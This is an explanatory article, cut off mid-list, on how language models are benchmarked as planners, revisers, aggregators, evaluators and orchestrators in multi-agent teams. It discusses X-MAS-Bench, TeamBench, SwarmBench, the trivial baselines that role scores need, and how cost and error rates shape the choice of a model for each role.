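# Benchmarking language models as components of multi-agent systems

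## Choosing a model for each role in a team of agents

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that carries out part of a task, using a prompt that describes its job and often tools such as a search engine and some form of memory. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of such systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain that as a task grows, the skills it needs compete for space in a single agent's prompt and in the limited text a model can take in at once, and they give the agent conflicting objectives. Splitting the work gives each agent a narrower job and allows each one to run on a different model.

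A role is the position an agent holds in one system, such as the planner in a given coding tool. A function is a kind of work found in many systems, such as answering, revising, aggregating, planning or evaluating. A candidate model is a model being considered for a role.

### One question through a small team

Suppose a team has a planner, two workers, a critic and an aggregator. This layout is close to X-MAS-Proto, a pipeline that Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) built in *X-MAS* to combine all five of those functions in one system. A user asks the team how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both.

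The planner receives the question and writes two short instructions. One tells worker A to count the multiples of 3 and of 5 and correct for the overlap. The other tells worker B to count the qualifying numbers in a block of 15 and use the repeating pattern. Each worker sees only the question and its own instruction. Worker A counts 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of 15, subtracts the 66, and returns 467 with its working. Worker B counts six qualifying numbers in each of 66 full blocks and five more in the last ten numbers, and returns 401.

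The critic now receives the question and worker A's answer. It replies that 66 numbers are in both lists, so they must be subtracted twice. Worker A reads this note along with its earlier text and revises its answer to 401. The aggregator reads the question and both final answers, and writes the reply to the user.

These agents exchanged only text. The harness, the code around the models, controls which text reaches which agent, runs the tools, parses the outputs, and sets the limits and retries. An error can spread at every handover. If the critic had approved 467, the aggregator would have had to guess between two confident answers. If the planner had given both workers the same faulty method, their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

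Handovers also lose information. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on mostly software tasks in which only the planner and the verifier (a critic with the final verdict) can read the full requirements. The executor, a worker that edits the files, sees a brief. Over 792 runs, 79% of the critical terms in the requirements appeared in the planner's messages, but only 24% appeared in the executor's tool calls or their results. An executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words, so 24% is a lower bound on how much of the requirements got through. Even so, a planner that understands the task perfectly may be of little use to the executor.

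### Why mix models

The agents in a homogeneous team all run on the same model, while those in a heterogeneous team run on different ones. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that most multi-agent work uses homogeneous teams, where any difference in expertise usually comes from a persona in the prompt. Heterogeneous teams have nevertheless reached office software. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) reported on 30 March on Critique, a feature in which OpenAI's GPT drafts a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. Microsoft makes Critique the default wherever a customer has enabled Anthropic's models.

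One reason to mix models is that different models may be better at different roles. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried every pairing of four models as planner and executor in five domains. In four of the five, the best model for a role was not the best model for the task as a whole. On software repair, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 scored 44 points higher than splitting the tasks between the two same-model teams at the same cost. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 8.1 points below that baseline. Mixing made almost no difference on questions about financial documents, because the four models were about equally good at them.

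Cost is a more dependable reason to use different models for different roles. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and some roles use far more tokens than others. The executors that Jiang and colleagues tested read about 200 times as many tokens as the planners wrote, and cost a median of six times as much per task. In *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, Mane (2026) attributes the cost of agents to the harness resending the instructions, the tool definitions and the whole conversation to the model at each step. A cheaper model in the role that reads the most therefore saves far more than a cheaper planner would. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a study of training teams by reinforcement learning, using smaller models for two of three roles cut the cost of model calls by 41.8% with almost no loss of performance. Those agents had trained together for the task, so a team of off-the-shelf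 models may not do as well.

Kim and colleagues found a similar saving on *TeamBench*. A team with a Google planner and an Anthropic executor and verifier passed 26.7% of runs for $20.52, while an all-Anthropic team passed 22.7% for $39.58. The mixed team's roughly halved cost is a more reliable finding than its higher pass rate, which reflects a difference of three runs out of 75.

People also hope that different models make different mistakes. Ye and colleagues argue that if a model has a fact wrong, other agents running on the same model are unlikely to correct it. A critic from another company might. How far this works depends on how strongly the models' answers move together, and a standard formula puts a number on that. If the answers of N agents have an average correlation of ρ, the group carries as much independent evidence as

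N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

separate agents. With ρ at zero, 30 agents count as 30. With ρ at one, they count as a single agent. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.886 for 30-agent homogeneous teams on a hard set of exam questions, which makes them worth 1.12 independent agents. Mixed teams had a correlation of 0.735 and were worth 1.34. That is an improvement, but a tiny one for the price of 30 agents.

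Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even across companies. This makes it harder to build a team that is both strong and varied.

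A vote among many models can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Giving weak models an equal vote probably explains some of the shortfall, but the models that erred on a question also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Choosing the voters for variety helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups picked for diversity with other groups of equal ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, by about 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions.

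Agents that only vote don't have to work together, but agents in most teams do, and mixing models can make them coordinate worse. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) put six mixed teams into a shared environment and compared each team's scores with the average its member models scored in single-model teams. All six coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Their scores on the basic tasks mostly rose, and five of the six had overall scores within 0.8 points of the single-model average. Coordination may have suffered because agents on different models have to reconcile different habits of communicating and planning ahead.

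### The size of the choice

Let M be the set of candidate models and H the number of roles. An assignment names one model for every role, so it is a tuple (m₁, …, m_H), and the set of all possible assignments is M^H. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, define the best assignment c as the one that maximises

J(c) = performance(c) − λ₁ · cost(c) − λ₂ · latency(c)

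where the two weights express how much the developer minds paying and waiting. Someone building a coding assistant may accept slightly worse answers for a much smaller bill. For a clinical tool the developer might set both weights near zero. No benchmark can supply these weights, since they depend on the application.

The number of possible assignments is the number of models raised to the power of the number of roles. Nine models and two roles give 9² = 81 assignments, and a developer can test all of them. The team that counted multiples of 3 and 5 has five roles if each worker can run on its own model, so 27 candidate models give 27⁵ = 14,348,907 assignments. Testing each on a hundred questions would take over 1.4 billion runs of the whole team, and adding one more role would multiply that number by 27.

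A benchmark that scores models role by role is appealing because testing 27 models in each of five roles takes only 135 tests, and a developer could then pick the top scorer for each role from a published list. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) states the assumption behind this approach, which is that the final result often improves as any one part of a system improves while the others stay fixed. Where that holds, a developer can upgrade one role at a time. The assumption fails where a model's usefulness depends on the models it works with. For example, a planner that writes terse instructions might suit a strong worker but give a weak one too little detail, so no single ranking of planners would be right for both teams.

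### Solo, role and team scores

A model can have three kinds of score. Its solo score is its result when it does the whole task alone. Its role score is its result in one function or role, with everything else fixed. A team score is the whole system's result on the final task, so strictly it belongs to an assignment of models to roles, and Jiang and colleagues accordingly test the team's configuration. A ranking of models by team score has to specify the teams. Usually each model fills every role in its own team.

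These scores can rank the same models differently. Hua and colleagues tested nine models in a two-role system on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. A planner passes work to a solver, which has search tools. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest of the nine on its own but the worst planner. It often answered from memory, so the solver never ran its searches. Ministral 3 8B, a small model and the cheapest planner in the test, delegated more reliably. With Opus as the solver, the system answered 74.27% of the questions correctly when Ministral planned and 31.71% when Opus did. A developer who chose models by their solo scores would have put Opus in both roles and got less than half the accuracy of the Ministral pairing.

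A model's team score can differ from its solo score even when it fills every role. Kim and colleagues ran 13 models on *TeamBench*, both alone and as complete teams of planner, executor and verifier. Claude Opus 4.7 came first in both conditions, with 35.6% alone and 37.8% as a team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20.0 points higher as a team and GPT-5.4 scored 15.6 higher, while GPT-5.4 Mini scored 4.4 lower. When the best score is under 38%, changes of that size can reorder much of a ranking. Models with low solo scores often gained, apparently because a plan gave them a structure they could not produce alone. Models that already did well had less to gain, and a mistaken verifier could spoil work that would otherwise have passed.

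### From single agents to roles

Early benchmarks scored models working alone. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models as single agents in eight environments, including a computer's command line, a database, a card game and a web shop. It divided each model's score in an environment by the average for all the tested models there, then averaged the eight ratios. This kept the easier environments from dominating the overall score, since models averaged 30.7 in the web shop but only 3.5 on lateral thinking puzzles. GPT-4's 61.1 in the shop became about 2.0, and its 16.6 on the puzzles became about 4.7. GPT-4 ranked first overall with 4.01, well ahead of Claude 2, which was second with 2.49. But GPT-3.5-turbo, fourth overall, beat GPT-4 in the shop and on the database tasks.

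In March 2025, *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whole teams, running five models through six scenarios: writing research proposals, building in Minecraft, diagnosing database faults, coding, bargaining, and playing the deception game Werewolf. Each model received a task score and a coordination score. For coordination, another language model rated the agents' communication and planning on five-point scales. GPT-4o-mini had the highest average task score. In Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B had the best coordination score of the five, 75.00, but its agents built almost nothing, scoring 0.21 on the task compared with 33.60 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the task scores describe each team as a whole, a developer could not use them to decide which model should plan and which should build. Two months later, Ye and colleagues released X-MAS-Bench, which scores models separately by function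 and by domain.

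## Testing one function at a time, with the other agents' outputs fixed

One way to test a model in a role is to prepare the other agents' work in advance and give every candidate the same material. Ye and colleagues used this method in X-MAS-Bench to test 27 open models, which anyone can download and run. Twenty are chatbots, including general models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and models specialized for fields such as medicine. The other seven are reasoners, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

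The benchmark tests each of the five functions in five domains (mathematics, coding, science, medicine and finance), which makes 25 function-domain pairs, or cells. Ye and colleagues took the questions from 21 existing test sets, usually at most 500 from each. They ran more than 1.7 million evaluations, about 2,500 for each model in each cell.

### What each test holds fixed

| Function | What the candidate receives | What is the same for every candidate | What the candidate returns | What earns the point |
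|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | A question | The question and the prompt | An answer | The answer matches the key |
| Revising | A question and a draft answer | The draft | A complete final answer | The final answer matches the key |
| Aggregating | A question and three answers | The three answers and their order | One combined answer | The combined answer matches the key |
| Evaluating | A question and an answer | The answer to judge | A verdict on whether the answer is correct | The verdict is right |
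| Planning | A question | The worker models that carry out the plan | Descriptions of the agents needed and their order of work | The workers' final answer matches the key |

Planning is scored differently from the other functions because a plan has no answer key. The candidate must describe its agents in a set format. The harness extracts the descriptions, passes them to the fixed workers and scores their output. Ye and colleagues ran this workflow at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, instead of the default of 0.5 used for the other tests.

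According to the README in Ye and colleagues' code repository, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct graded the answers. It is also one of the 27 candidates, so it graded its own answers too. Comparing an answer with a key is easier than judging it unaided, and any bias towards the model's own answers may be slight, but the paper reports no check of these grades against human ones.

### One question in all five tests

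The examples below use the earlier question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. The correct answer is 401. The fixed inputs are invented to show how the tests differ.

In the answering test, the candidate sees only the question and earns the point by replying 401.

In the revising test, the candidate also sees worker A's first draft, which gave 467. It earns the point if its final answer is 401, whether it found the draft's mistake or ignored the draft and counted for itself.

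In the aggregating test, the candidate receives three answers, always in the order 467, 401, 467. If it gives the majority answer, 467, it earns no point.

In the evaluating test, the model receives the question and the answer 467. It earns the point by calling that answer wrong, even if it cannot produce the correct one.

In the planning test, the candidate might ask one agent to count the multiples and another to check the total in blocks of 15. Fixed workers then follow those instructions, so the score depends on them as well as on the plan. A sensible plan scores zero if a worker makes an arithmetic error, and a useless one still gets the point if the workers could have solved the problem without it.

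### The published scores

Each cell of this table gives the best chatbot and its score out of 100. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Qwen2.5-32B, 69.2 | Qwen2.5-32B, 80.3 | Qwen2.5-72B, 60.7 | Qwen2.5-72B, 70.4 | Qwen2.5-72B, 74.0 |
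| Revising | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen2.5-14B, 68.4 | Qwen2.5-7B, 79.2 | Qwen2.5-72B, 60.6 | Llama-3.1-70B, 71.0 | Qwen2.5-72B, 70.9 |
| Aggregating | Llama-3.1-70B, 77.4 | Qwen2.5-72B, 85.5 | Llama-3.1-70B, 67.3 | Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, 73.4 | Qwen2.5-14B, 73.6 |
| Evaluating | Qwen2.5-32B, 79.0 | Qwen2.5-14B, 55.4 | Llama-3.1-70B, 67.9 | Llama-3.1-70B, 70.5 | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-14B, 72.6 |
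| Planning | Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, 65.0 | Llama-3.1-70B, 71.0 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 55.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 65.4 | Qwen2.5-72B, 64.7 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that no single model is best everywhere, and the table supports this. Ten chatbots came first or tied for first in at least one cell, though Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each did so in seven. Larger models did not always score higher. At revising code, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.2 and Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times as large, scored 77.3. Many of the margins are under a point, so they may not reflect real differences.

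When the reasoners are included, they rank first in 17 of the 25 cells, and the best score for answering mathematics questions rises from 69.2 to 80.5. All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores are now more useful for studying the method than for choosing a model.

### Revising or solving again

A role score means little without a trivial baseline, which is the score that a rule requiring no skill would get on the same inputs. For example, a reviser can copy the draft, an aggregator can take the majority answer, an evaluator can always reply "correct", and a planner can always hand over the same default plan. Ye and colleagues report none of these baselines. Readers cannot estimate them from the known accuracy of the models that wrote the fixed drafts and answers, because neither the paper nor the README names those models. The README does link to the benchmark's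 full results, which may be enough to calculate the baselines.

The revising scores are suspiciously close to the answering scores. Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.2 when it answered mathematics questions afresh and 68.2 when it revised a draft. In nine cases, the same chatbot appears in the top three for both functions in the same domain. Its two scores are within 1.4 points in seven of those cases, and the average change across the nine is close to zero. These models did well on both tests, so the others may behave differently. Still, the similarity is roughly what one would expect if the models set the draft aside and solved the question again.

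Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, tested that explanation with an experiment. One model wrote a draft and a second model revised it. The second model also answered the question with no draft, and then "revised" an empty draft that had the right format and no content. For a multiple-choice question, the empty draft gave two vague reasons and an arbitrary letter. For code, it was a program that did nothing. The overall gain then splits into three parts:

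revised − draft = (revised − empty draft) + (empty draft − afresh) + (afresh − draft)

The first part is the effect of the draft's content. The second is the effect of being asked to review something of that shape, and the third is the difference between the two models' ability to solve the question. These are the percentages of correct answers for one pair of models, in both directions, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench):

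| Task | Drafter and reviser | Draft | Reviser answering afresh | Reviser with empty draft | Reviser with real draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | GPT-4o-mini, then Gemini Flash | 33.3 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 87.4 |
| Science | Gemini Flash, then GPT-4o-mini | 89.9 | 34.3 | 30.8 | 57.6 |
| Code | GPT-4o-mini, then Gemini Flash | 28.5 | 43.1 | 86.0 | 78.1 |
| Code | Gemini Flash, then GPT-4o-mini | 43.7 | 28.2 | 26.5 | 51.6 |

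The 54-point gain after revision in the first row came entirely from giving the question to a stronger model, since Gemini Flash did slightly better without the draft. The score of 87.4 therefore reflects how well Gemini Flash solves the questions rather than how well it revises drafts.

On the code task, giving Gemini Flash an empty program as the draft doubled its score, from 43.1 to 86.0. Ning and colleagues think the empty program made the model treat the task as completing a submission, so it added the input and output handling that a program needs to run. Gemini Flash scored 7.9 points lower with a real draft from the weaker model than with the empty one, apparently because it kept some of the draft's bad design decisions.

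The second row best shows why a copying baseline is needed. GPT-4o-mini clearly used Gemini Flash's drafts, since it scored 34.3 alone and 57.6 with them, but copying every draft unchanged would have scored 89.9.

All this suggests that Qwen2.5-7B may have won at revising code by leaving most of the drafts unchanged. It was not among the top three chatbots at writing code, so it scored at most 72.3 there, yet it scored 79.2 at revising. Qwen2.5-32B was the best at writing code, with 80.3, but was not in the top three at revising, so it scored at most 77.3. If the fixed drafts were correct nearly 80% of the time, a small model that mostly left them alone would beat a larger one that rewrote them. Qwen2.5-7B may also simply be good at revising. Knowing how accurate the drafts were would largely settle which explanation is right.

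In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three models of about the same size revised the same drafts, written by Qwen2.5-7B, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Pangu-7B scored 92.07, DeepSeek-7B 86.59 and Qwen2.5-7B 79.27. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that Pangu-7B is good at critique and correction. That may be right, but Pangu-7B's revising score falls between its scores when it solves the problems alone, which are 84.15% with its thinking mode off and 95.73% with it on. Qwen2.5-7B, which scored lowest, was also the only model revising its own work.

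### Weighing answers or counting them

Aggregators seem to gain more from their fixed inputs than revisers do. Qwen2.5-72B scored 77.1 when it wrote code alone and 85.5 when it combined three existing answers. In science, Qwen2.5-32B's score rose from 60.0 to 66.7. But a majority vote among the three answers might have raised scores as much. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so the natural baseline for coding is to return the answer from whichever of the three agents is most accurate overall.

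The wording of the prompt can make an aggregation test almost meaningless. Li and colleagues instructed their aggregator to "vote for the most frequent answer as final answer". An aggregator that obeys this prompt only has to count, so it is unsurprising that their three models got similar scores on school science questions (91.38, 92.15 and 92.58).

A test can show whether a model weighs the other agents' outputs or just counts them only if the two methods lead to different answers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed the fixed inputs in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* around this requirement. In one of their three scenarios, a model plays the chairs who decide whether a machine-learning conference accepts a paper. It can read the paper, the authors' reply and four reviews. In the control version, three detailed reviews support the conference's actual decision and one vague review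 opposes it. In the adversarial version, three vague reviews oppose that decision and the only detailed review supports it.

With the control reviews and a basic prompt, every model sided with the majority at least 96% of the time, so a chair that only counted votes would look as good as one that read the arguments. The models differed much more on the adversarial reviews. Claude Opus 5 followed the vague majority on 20% of papers and GLM-5.3 on 71%, with the other six in between.

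A model that sides with the majority might have reached the same decision from the paper alone, so Xie and colleagues measured how often each model did so with no reviews, as a baseline. On average, the vague majority added 17 percentage points to that rate. It added nothing for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. The conference's real decisions are only a reference point, and some of them may have been wrong.

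When Xie and colleagues listed the chair's duties in the prompt, including a duty to overrule recommendations that merely tally votes, the models followed the vague majority in 28% of cases, down from 48%. Some models also disagreed more often with the well-argued majority in the control version. GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement with it fell from 99% to 84%.

The other two scenarios cover different parts of a senior agent's job. When the models acted as judges, they repeated a false procedural fact planted in one lawyer's argument in only 2.9% of rulings. They did much worse as committee chairs summarising evidence, where they left out both of the witness's limitations for between 20% and 65% of the claims they cited, depending on the model. A single aggregation score would combine these abilities.

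### When "correct" is the best guess

In X-MAS-Bench, the best chatbot at judging code scored 55.4 and the best reasoner 56.2. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper does not report how many of the fixed answers were correct. If the share is p, an evaluator that always replies "correct" scores p and one that always replies "wrong" scores 1 − p, so one of the two must score at least 50%. If the fixed programs were about as good as those of the best three chatbots, which solved between 72% and 80% of the coding questions, always replying "correct" would beat every evaluator in the benchmark by a wide margin.

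An evaluator can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. Its accuracy depends on both rates and on p:

accuracy = p × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false-positive rate)

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checking, reports both rates for a number of judges. A language model checking solutions to mathematics problems had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. Leniency of this kind is common but not universal. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The two judges faced different test sets, so the figures do not show which is better. Putting them into the formula does show how far an accuracy score depends on the mix of fixed answers:

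| Share of fixed answers that are correct | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Always replying "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69.9% | 90.6% | 20% |
| 50% | 75.1% | 79.4% | 50% |
| 90% | 82.1% | 64.5% | 90% |

The strict judge is more accurate until about 58% of the answers are correct, and the lenient one is more accurate after that, even though neither judge has changed. A benchmark that published both error rates would let a developer estimate a judge's accuracy on a particular team's answers and decide which error does more harm. A critic that wrongly rejects good code wastes a round of revision, while one that accepts bad code may let it reach the user.

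The error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a model that is good at solving problems is more likely to accept a wrong solution written by itself or a closely related model. Nine of the 20 chatbots in X-MAS-Bench belong to the Qwen2.5 family. If a Qwen2.5 model wrote the fixed answers, only those nine were judging work from their own family, even though all 20 saw identical text.

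### Planning for workers that never change

The planning scores are closer together than any others. First and third place are less than a point apart in every domain except finance, where the gap is 1.5 points. In medicine, for example, the top three chatbots scored 65.4, 65.3 and 65.2. By comparison, the top three answering scores in coding span eight points.

The paper's tables give a reason to be wary of such gaps. Ye and colleagues published one top-three table for chatbots and another that also includes reasoners, and the planning scores for science differ between the two. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scores 55.5 in one and 56.1 in the other, a difference of 0.6 points, which is larger than the 0.4 points between first and third place in the chatbot table. Third place also changes from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B to Qwen2.5-72B, even though Qwen2.5-72B is a chatbot and was eligible for both tables.

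The fixed workers probably account for much of the crowding. They do the solving, so their ability limits what even an excellent plan can achieve. In all five domains, the best planning score is lower than the best answering score. Qwen2.5-32B scored 80.3 when it wrote code itself and 70.1 when it planned for the workers, so a developer who could run it would have gotten better results by asking it directly. Without a default-plan baseline, there is no way to tell whether any of the plans helped the workers.

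Li and colleagues got a similar result, with their three planners scoring 67.93, 68.69 and 69.07 on a set of arithmetic word problems. They could not use saved outputs, because what an executor does depends on the plan it receives. Instead, they ran the executor at temperature zero, so that differences in the results would come from the plans. This makes the comparison cleaner, but most executors can solve a short word problem without a plan, which leaves the planner little to contribute. The planner has much more to do in *TeamBench*, where the executor never sees the full requirements.

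No reasoning model ranked in the top three for planning in any domain, although reasoning models led most other combinations of function and domain. They may plan badly, perhaps because they try to solve the problem instead of dividing it up. They may also have run out of tokens or broken the required format, in which case the score reflects the harness as much as the model.

### The drafts another team would produce

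With fixed inputs, every candidate gets the same material, so none benefits from luck in the earlier steps. A tester pays for the drafts once and can reuse them for years. The tester can also change a single feature of the input, as Xie and colleagues did with the reviews, and see what effect it has.

The price is that a candidate chosen this way will go on to work with different material. Revision shows how much this can matter. Let d be the share of drafts that are correct, f the share of wrong drafts that a reviser fixes, and b the share of right drafts that it breaks. The reviser's score is then

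d × (1 − b) + (1 − d) × f

while copying the draft scores d. Ning and colleagues published enough detail to calculate f and b. On the science questions, GPT-5-mini fixed 51 of the 76 wrong drafts it received from Gemini Flash Lite, or 67%, and broke 16 of the 122 right ones, or 13%. This took accuracy from 61.6% to 79.3%, a very respectable gain. But if the same reviser joined a team whose drafts were 90% correct, and its two rates stayed the same, it would bring accuracy down to about 85%. Revision helps only while d is below f / (f + b), which comes to about 84% here. A benchmark with mediocre drafts rewards models that rewrite a lot, and those are the wrong models for a team whose drafts are already good.

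The rates would also change somewhat. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, GPT-5-mini broke 37 of the 57 right drafts it received from the same drafter. Many of those drafts were probably lucky guesses with weak reasoning, so a reviser has little reason to trust them. So f and b describe how a model handles a certain kind of draft, and a new drafter or subject can change both.

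A benchmark can reduce this problem by using drafts from several authors of different strength and reporting results separately for each author. If the ranking of revisers stays the same whether the drafts are 30% or 90% correct, a developer can trust it in more settings. If the ranking reverses, separate results are more useful than an average, which would hide the reversal.

A developer who already has a team running can take the easier option of saving the drafts and answers that its agents exchange and testing new revisers, critics and aggregators on them. The inputs then come from the models that the new component would work with, until someone replaces one of those models. Saved messages are less useful for choosing a planner, because each new plan changes what the workers do, and the developer has to run them to see the result.

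## Testing models that direct or coordinate other agents

An orchestrator is the agent that divides a task, hands the parts to workers and combines the results. X-MAS-Bench could test planning with one prompt because its planners wrote a single plan and stopped. An orchestrator keeps making decisions as results come in, and each decision changes the input it receives next.

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, describe the process as a loop. At step t, the orchestrator sees a state sₜ, which contains the task and everything returned so far. It takes an action aₜ, which is either to finish with an answer or to delegate a subtask. To delegate, it chooses a worker's instructions, context, tools and model. The worker sends back a result oₜ, and the next state is

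sₜ₊₁ = δ(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

where δ is the rule that adds the new result to the record.

In the counting example, one orchestrator might ask for the multiples of 3 and 5, get back 467, and have to decide whether to trust it. Another might ask about blocks of 15, get back 401, and need only a quick check, so by the second step the two face different problems. Giving the second orchestrator a saved transcript of the first one's work would instead test how well it continues another model's plan. A tester can still keep the tasks, the workers' models, the tools and the harness the same.

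*OrchBench* (2026) scores orchestration plans by running them through a deterministic simulator, which is cheaper than running a live team for every candidate. The leading model varied by task type, and the top two were within 0.0052 of each other on all four types compared. But a simulator can include only the failures its designers thought of, and coping with workers' unexpected mistakes is a large part of directing other agents.

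### Directing a shared pool of workers

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) uses live workers and has eight tasks with 50 samples each. For every sample, the orchestrator creates workers as it goes, giving each one a role, tools, a subtask and one of six inexpensive models. It chooses the models using short descriptions based on public information. The workers can run at the same time, and the orchestrator combines what they return.

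The orchestrator is not allowed to use tools or answer the task on its own, and the harness hides part of the material from it. These rules are meant to stop a knowledgeable model from doing well without directing other agents.

In the treasure hunt, for example, the orchestrator stays at a base on a 9-by-9 map that is mostly hidden. It creates scouts, which explore, collect keys and open chests, and carriers, which bring the opened chests back. Each discovery changes what the orchestrator should ask for next. The score is the value of the delivered chests as a share of the total, so a team that opens every chest but delivers none gets zero.

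The table gives scores out of 100. The last column is the best result from any of the six worker models doing the task alone.

| Task | Main skill | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Best open model | Best worker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Decomposition | 82.97 | 60.00 | 69.00 | 31.56 |
| Downloading the right files | Decomposition | 87.84 | 61.50 | 79.45 | 45.66 |
| Reading many documents | Decomposition | 48.82 | 46.90 | 39.00 | 20.10 |
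| Reviewing a research paper | Delegation | 77.17 | 81.43 | 78.17 | 68.56 |
| Finding the cause of a software failure | Delegation | 10.00 | 5.50 | 8.82 | 3.19 |
| Treasure hunt | Delegation | 10.33 | 2.38 | 8.33 | 2.13 |
| Writing a long survey | Aggregation | 48.19 | 58.74 | 45.83 | 33.43 |
| Filling a table from web searches | Aggregation | 38.67 | 31.67 | 35.20 | 8.13 |

Of the ten models tested, GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.49, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 43.51. Three open models, Qwen3.5-397B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1, came next, within 0.4 points of each other. Qwen3-30B came last with 25.15. All ten models date from 2025 or the first half of 2026, but the list was already out of date when it appeared, since another benchmark had tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 by June.

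The rules do not fully separate directing from solving. Gao and colleagues let the orchestrator see more in mathematics than in any other task. The best worker scored 31.56 in mathematics when working alone, while a team directed by GPT-5.4 scored 82.97. Good decomposition may explain some of the difference, but GPT-5.4 could also have solved the problem itself and put the solution in a worker's instructions. Qwen3-30B, the weakest orchestrator overall, came third in mathematics, as one would expect if scores in that task depend mostly on mathematical ability.

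On two of the three delegation tasks, the software failures and the treasure hunt, no orchestrator scored above 10.33, so these tasks are of little use for judging which model delegates best.

### What the extra workers cost and save

Gao and colleagues count the cost of every model call, including those made by the workers. Runs that cost more generally scored higher on mathematics and file downloads, but not on most of the other tasks. Qwen3-30B often cost more than the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and still did worse. A weak orchestrator can send its workers on extra rounds, so a model with a low price per token may still be expensive to run.

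The researchers checked whether teams did better only because they spent more. They let Claude Haiku 4.5 work alone, revising its answer until it had spent as much as the team it directed. Haiku's score on long surveys rose from 26.19 to 31.25, while the team scored 40.50. The team also did better at reading documents and searching the web, but not at diagnosing software failures. The team could use five other models as well as Haiku, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of good direction.

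Two measures describe how the teams used time. The parallelism rate is the average number of workers running at once, counting only periods when at least one is running. The parallelism gain is

(time spent in model calls + time spent in tool calls) / elapsed time

If four workers run in parallel for ten minutes and the orchestrator then spends ten minutes alone combining their reports, the parallelism rate is 4. The calls total 50 minutes and the job takes 20, so the gain is only 2.5. In the experiment, Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate, but Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate rate.

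The gain can still overstate how much time a wasteful team saves. If two of those four workers had repeated the other two's work, the gain would still be 2.5, although the repeated work saved no time. Comparing the team's elapsed time with that of a competent single agent would avoid this.

### Judging the process

An orchestrator can get a low final score because it divided the task badly, chose the wrong workers or misused their results. To tell these apart, Gao and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and score decomposition, delegation and aggregation separately, each from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 had the highest and steadiest scores. Models consistently scored lowest on aggregation, and weaker models did especially badly on it.

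To check the judge, a human annotator scored 50 runs from each task. The correlations between the two sets of scores were:

| Skill | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 0.793 | 0.701 |
| Delegation | 0.770 | 0.684 |
| Aggregation | 0.726 | 0.739 |

These correlations show decent agreement about which runs were better. They are weaker support for the claim that aggregation is the hardest skill, because correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. A judge that marked every aggregation 15 points too low would have the same correlations. There was also only one annotator, so it is unknown how closely two people would have agreed.

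### Giving workers only the access they need

An orchestrator can finish a task and still manage it carelessly, for example by letting every worker open every file. Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ClawArena-Team*, published in June, built this into the score. Their 41 office-style scenarios contain 258 rounds of questions, and files change between some of the rounds. The orchestrator reads only text and can open only part of the workspace, so it has to rely on workers for the rest. It has six operations to perform:

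- create a worker with its own prompt, model, tools and list of permitted files
- send images and video to a worker that can process them, and audio to one that can process sound
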